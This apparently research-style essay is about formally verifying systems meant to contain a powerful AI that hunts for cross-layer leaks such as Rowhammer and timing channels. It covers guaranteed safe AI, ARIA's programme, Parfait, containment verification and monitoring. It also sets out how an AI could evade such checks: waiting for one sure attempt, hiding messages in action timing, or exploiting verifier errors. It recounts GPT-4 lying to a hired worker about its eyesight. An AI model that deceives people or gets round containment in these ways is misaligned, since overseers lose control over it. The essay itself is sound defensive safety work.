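The premises apply mainly to a search that stumbles on leaks. Such a search needs leaking plans to be common enough to turn up by chance, and it needs a score that rewards them. Without that reward, it doesn't favour leaking plans over others. An AI that seeks a leak needs neither condition. It can find a very rare plan by reasoning, and its goal may be something the score doesn't measure, such as copying a secret. It could also accept a lower score to reach the leak, or wait until a single attempt is likely to work. Omohundro's adversaries are of this kind.

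The behaviour alone may not show which of the two happened. This was partly what the dispute over the DeepSeek prover was about, since the model could have picked up its trick from a single lucky reward. Reports of seeking can also leave out how much people helped. In 2023, news coverage said GPT-4 had decided by itself to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the browser. However, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model came up with the excuse of poor eyesight by itself.

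If training repeatedly rewards a language model for leaks it stumbles into, the model might learn that lower layers are worth trying, and then deliberately look for leaks on machines it has never used. Nobody seems to have tested this under a verified constraint. An experimenter could train a model on a machine where exploiting one leak is rewarded, move it to a machine where that leak is closed and a different one is open, and see whether it finds the new leak faster than a model without that training.

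## Designing verified systems to withstand a searching AI

An AI that searches for leaks will concentrate on a proof's weakest assumption. Designers can prove more of the assumptions, or keep the AI away from the conditions in which those assumptions fail.

The best-known plan for applying verification to powerful AI is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and the *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

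The verifier can check the AI's outputs one at a time, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced them. This answers an objection in Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, but not the objection that somebody still has to show that the formal model matches the world.

### Errors in the world model

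Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every possible effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. They rank models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands ranks low, a causal model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics ranks higher still. Designers can mix them, for instance by using a strict model for a car's sensors and a looser one for pedestrians.

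Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to prove a system safe, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Dickson similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions.

The guarantee can allow for some error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

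$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. A controller that acts once a minute takes almost two years to run a million steps, but a program can run them in under a second.

But $\epsilon$ has to hold for every plan the verifier might accept. An engineer who estimated it from ordinary programs would get a number far too small for a Rowhammer program that a search picked.

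Some critics say the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can carry out a dangerous plan only if it can predict the world well, and that if such an AI is possible, so is a good enough model. This argument is less convincing for cross-layer leaks. An AI needs to understand only a few rows of one chip to exploit Rowhammer, but the verifier's model has to be right about everything the AI might try. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so engineers can test them.

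### From gatekeepers to tools

ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has supported this idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. One aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". But general-purpose models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its plans to fund specialised AI systems for this work because frontier models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities.

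The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for those systems into tools for modelling and proof. Its new director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now puts more weight on making society's systems harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. The original idea still has support elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research areas.

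AI is also making proofs easier to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that AI agents, with human review, verified parts of the messaging protocol in a four-week project. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, where cross-layer leaks arise.

### One proof from specification to circuit

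A hardware security module is a device that stores a secret key and uses it on request, for example to sign certificates. Even someone who takes over the attached computer shouldn't be able to extract the key. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues present Parfait, a framework from MIT and New York University. They used it to verify four modules, made by running two applications on each of two processors. For one signing module, the theorem connects a 40-line specification to 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description, so the module reveals nothing the specification doesn't allow, even through timing.

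Ordinary refinement can lose secrecy, so Parfait uses a stronger relation that compares two situations. In one, an attacker sets the real module's input wires and reads its output wires at every clock cycle. In the other, the attacker is connected to an emulator that doesn't have the key. The emulator can only send commands to the specification, such as a request to sign a message, and use the answers. If the emulator can reproduce the real module's output at every cycle, that output reveals no more about the key than the answers do. If the real software took longer when a key bit was 1, the emulator, which works with dummy data, would respond at the wrong time and the proof would fail.

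Parfait's proof passes through five layers. Knox, the earlier framework in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, went straight from the specification to the circuit. That gap was too large for its automatic solver, so Knox couldn't handle public-key cryptography. Parfait's relation is transitive, so the proofs between neighbouring layers combine into a single proof from the top layer to the bottom.

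Checking a signing module took 80 to 100 hours on a single processor core. The verified compiler also produces slow code. With it, the module made 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 8.1 with an ordinary compiler and about 13 for two commercial modules on different hardware.

The proof by Athalye and colleagues doesn't cover leaks through power use, temperature or electromagnetic radiation. Their method also can't yet handle processors that execute instructions out of order, such as the fast ones in laptops and servers. Because the proof measures time in clock cycles, it couldn't rule out a leak like Hertzbleed, in which the length of a cycle changes.

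Parfait verifies one fixed program, but containing an AI that keeps submitting new programs requires hardware that can isolate all of them. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, proves such isolation for a multicore RISC-V processor. Programs that share the processor observably behave as if each ran on its own machine, connected only by an agreed interface. Switching to another program is like discarding one machine and starting a new one. The specification contains no shared caches or predictors, so the proof rules out leaks through them, including undiscovered ones. The proof still assumes that the physical chip behaves like its circuit description.

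### Limiting what the AI may submit

Another approach leaves the lower layers as they are and gives the AI fewer ways to affect them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this to an agent framework, the software that turns a language model's output into actions such as writing a file or sending a message. The AI can only choose from a fixed set of action types. The proof shows that the framework obeys its policy whatever the AI picks, so the theorem holds however capable the AI is.

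Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a very small framework, using language models to write the specification and proof. The method can forbid sending data to an unapproved address, but it can't determine whether a permitted message is true. It also assumes *effect exclusivity*, meaning that everything the AI does to the outside world passes through the verified interface. Bugs in the operating system or hardware can break this assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox. An AI could also break it by encoding a message in the delays between permitted actions, unless the framework released each action at a fixed time.

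If an AI is allowed to run programs, its limits have to apply to those programs too. A program without a clock can't directly measure how long a memory access takes. A limit on memory accesses would make Rowhammer harder. An attack on DDR5 needs about 5,000 activations on each side of the victim row, or 10,000 in total. If four programs share the memory and each can access it only 2,000 times between refreshes, their combined 8,000 accesses are too few for the attack.

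But this allows only 8,000 accesses to the entire memory, about 1.3% of the activations that a single bank can perform in that time. A limit for each row would slow memory much less, but enforcing it requires counters and knowledge of the chip's layout. The limit also depends on a measured threshold. Olgun and colleagues saw thresholds in older chips change by at least 21%, and a fall of that size would reduce a threshold of 10,000 to 7,900, making 8,000 accesses unsafe.

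### Is information easier to keep out than in?

The forum post *Side-channels* offers an argument for removing clocks. Someone outside a computer can measure its timing, sound and magnetic field, but a program inside has only its inputs and its own calculations. If the computer correctly evaluates a deterministic function $f$ on an input $x$, the answer is $f(x)$ whatever the computer's surroundings, so the program can't learn anything about them that $x$ doesn't reveal. The running time may depend on the surroundings, but a program without a clock can't observe it.

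According to the post, developers could keep a specialised AI from learning any facts about, say, virology. They would have to train it on data unrelated to our world, such as games of Go against itself, in a sandbox with error-correcting memory and no clock, network or source of randomness. Ordinary sandboxes aren't this strict, but blockchain contracts already run in fully deterministic environments because every computer in the network has to get the same result.

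One commenter objected that when several processor cores split a sum, the rounding error reveals something about how they split it, much as the detector neurons of Szász and colleagues reveal a machine's order of addition. This doesn't refute the argument, because the order is then part of $f$, but it does give the program information about its machine. Another commenter mentioned Spectre, which lets code in a web page read data outside its sandbox. The poster replied that such code needs a clock or a substitute for one, such as memory shared between threads.

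A more serious objection is that hardware doesn't always evaluate $f$ correctly. Cosmic rays, heat, processor bugs and draining memory cells can cause errors. The poster cited a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took perhaps one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of faults is at most 0.06. A fault from a cosmic ray would also give the program practically no information about life on Earth.

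This reply deals with accidental faults, but a program can also cause faults. The second commenter suggested, without claiming it would work, that Rowhammer might serve as a crude clock, because the number of accesses needed to flip a bit depends on how quickly they follow one another. RAMBleed, which reads other programs' data through bit flips, is better evidence against the post. A program can detect the flips without a clock by reading its own memory, although preparing the attack might require one. Error correction makes such attacks harder, but GPUThor showed that it can fail.

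The asymmetry holds only on hardware that computes correctly even when a program is trying to make it fail. Limits on memory access would help hardware meet this condition. The argument is of little use for today's language models, because their training data is full of facts about the world and agents usually need network access to do their work.

### Rejecting whatever the model can't rule out

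A verifier can be cautious about its own model. Let $W$ be the set of all the ways the world might work, given what engineers know. The verifier accepts a plan $a$ only if

$$\text{safe}(a,w) \quad \text{for all } w \in W$$

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as having a range of possible behaviours and requiring a plan to be safe for each one. Linux's eBPF verifier already treats mispredicted branches similarly, as Murray's certifier does rounding errors.

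A larger $W$ makes accepted plans safer but leaves fewer of them. Murray's certifier, for example, approved fewer than half as many colour photographs once it allowed for the worst possible rounding. Developers could penalise an AI during training for every plan the verifier rejects, so that it learns to propose simple plans that are easy to check. This training would also reward it for finding harmful plans that the verifier wrongly accepts.

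The remaining assumption is that $W$ includes the real world. Before 2014, a careful model of memory might have allowed for random errors but probably not for Rowhammer, so a verifier using that model would have accepted a Rowhammer program. A stricter rule is to reject any plan that takes the hardware outside the range engineers have tested. This rule could have stopped Rowhammer before anyone knew about it, but only if the engineers had thought to record how often programs activated each row.

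If the world model is a trained network, the AI may also find plans that the network is confidently wrong about. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing safety checkers against attackers who target the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can also check an assumption while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a proof that covers certain roads and weather. Monitors check that the car is still in those conditions, and a backup system takes over if it is about to leave them. The backup has a shorter specification, and its proof relies on weaker assumptions. Ammann wants monitors to compare incoming observations with the model, because a mismatch could reveal an effect that the model's designers never considered.

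A monitor can itself cause a leak. The DDR5 standard includes activation counters to monitor for Rowhammer, but their alerts created a new timing channel. The counters also slow the memory down.

A monitor has to measure the right quantity and react in time. In the simulated attack on the X-38 spacecraft, every sensor reading stayed normal while the vehicle drifted off course. An attack on DDR5 can finish in half a millisecond, so a check every 10 milliseconds would be too slow. A backup controller can stop a robot before it hits a wall, but some harm, such as a leaked key, can't be undone.

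Because the four approaches miss different things, a designer would probably combine them. The table shows how each would deal with three known leaks.

| Approach | Timing through a shared cache | Rowhammer | Resonance in a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof down to the circuit | Covers it on simple processors | Misses it, because the model is digital | Needs a physical model of the arm as well |
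| Limits on programs or commands | Removing clocks helps | Limiting accesses helps | Limiting repeated pushes helps |
| Rejecting uncertain plans | Works if the model includes the cache | Works if the model includes bit flips | Works if the model includes vibration |
| Monitoring | Hard to tell from normal cache use | Works with a counter for each row | Often has several swings in which to react |

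### When layers can be verified separately

Timing makes it difficult to verify each layer once and reuse the result, which would save a great deal of work. Lau explains that timing channels often come from several components interacting, for example when two instructions compete for the same part of the processor. Examining each component alone will generally not reveal these channels.

Lau's solution is to include timing in each component's specification. Some multipliers finish early if either number is zero, so their specification allows the duration to depend on that, but on nothing else about the numbers. A cache's specification allows its delays to depend on which addresses a program has used, but never on secret data stored there. Neither specification gives an exact number of cycles, so engineers can make a component faster without redoing the proofs of everything that uses it.

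Parfait separates the layers only partly. Moving to the second processor took two hours and ten new lines of proof. But only its circuit-level model includes time, so a tool still has to check every new combination of program and processor.

Two layers can be verified separately if the interface between them describes every way they affect each other and the lower layer's guarantee holds for everything the upper layer might do. The usual guarantee about memory, that a cell changes only when something writes to it, fails the second condition. A better guarantee is that this holds as long as no row is activated more than $r$ times between refreshes. Chip engineers can then test that claim while software engineers prove that all the programs together stay within this limit.

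### A signing module and an open network

Both conditions are realistic for a signing module. It runs one fixed program and accepts two commands, one to set its keys and one to sign. An AI on the attached computer can send it any sequence of bits, and Parfait's theorem covers every sequence. To extract the key, the AI would need a physical effect it could produce or detect through a few digital wires. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other narrow targets, such as AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time.

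An AI that acts on the internet is a much harder case. A commenter on Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a server running an old version of the MySQL database (5.1.32). The specification can't name a bug that nobody knows about, and the program might reach many other systems with unknown bugs.

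A verified interface could restrict the AI to certain servers and types of request, but it couldn't guarantee that those requests are harmless. A verifier that rejected every request it couldn't prove safe would block almost all of them. The AI's operator can't monitor what happens inside someone else's server, and might learn of the damage only afterwards. As the commenter pointed out, this is one of the easier cases, because people can reproduce the behavior of software exactly, unlike that of living cells.

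The other option is to verify the servers. ARIA's programme has moved in this direction, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is some evidence that this can work. In an earlier US military research programme, according to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Owners can verify their servers without knowing anything about the AI. But this protects only the servers whose owners do it, and their proofs, too, will depend on assumptions about hardware.
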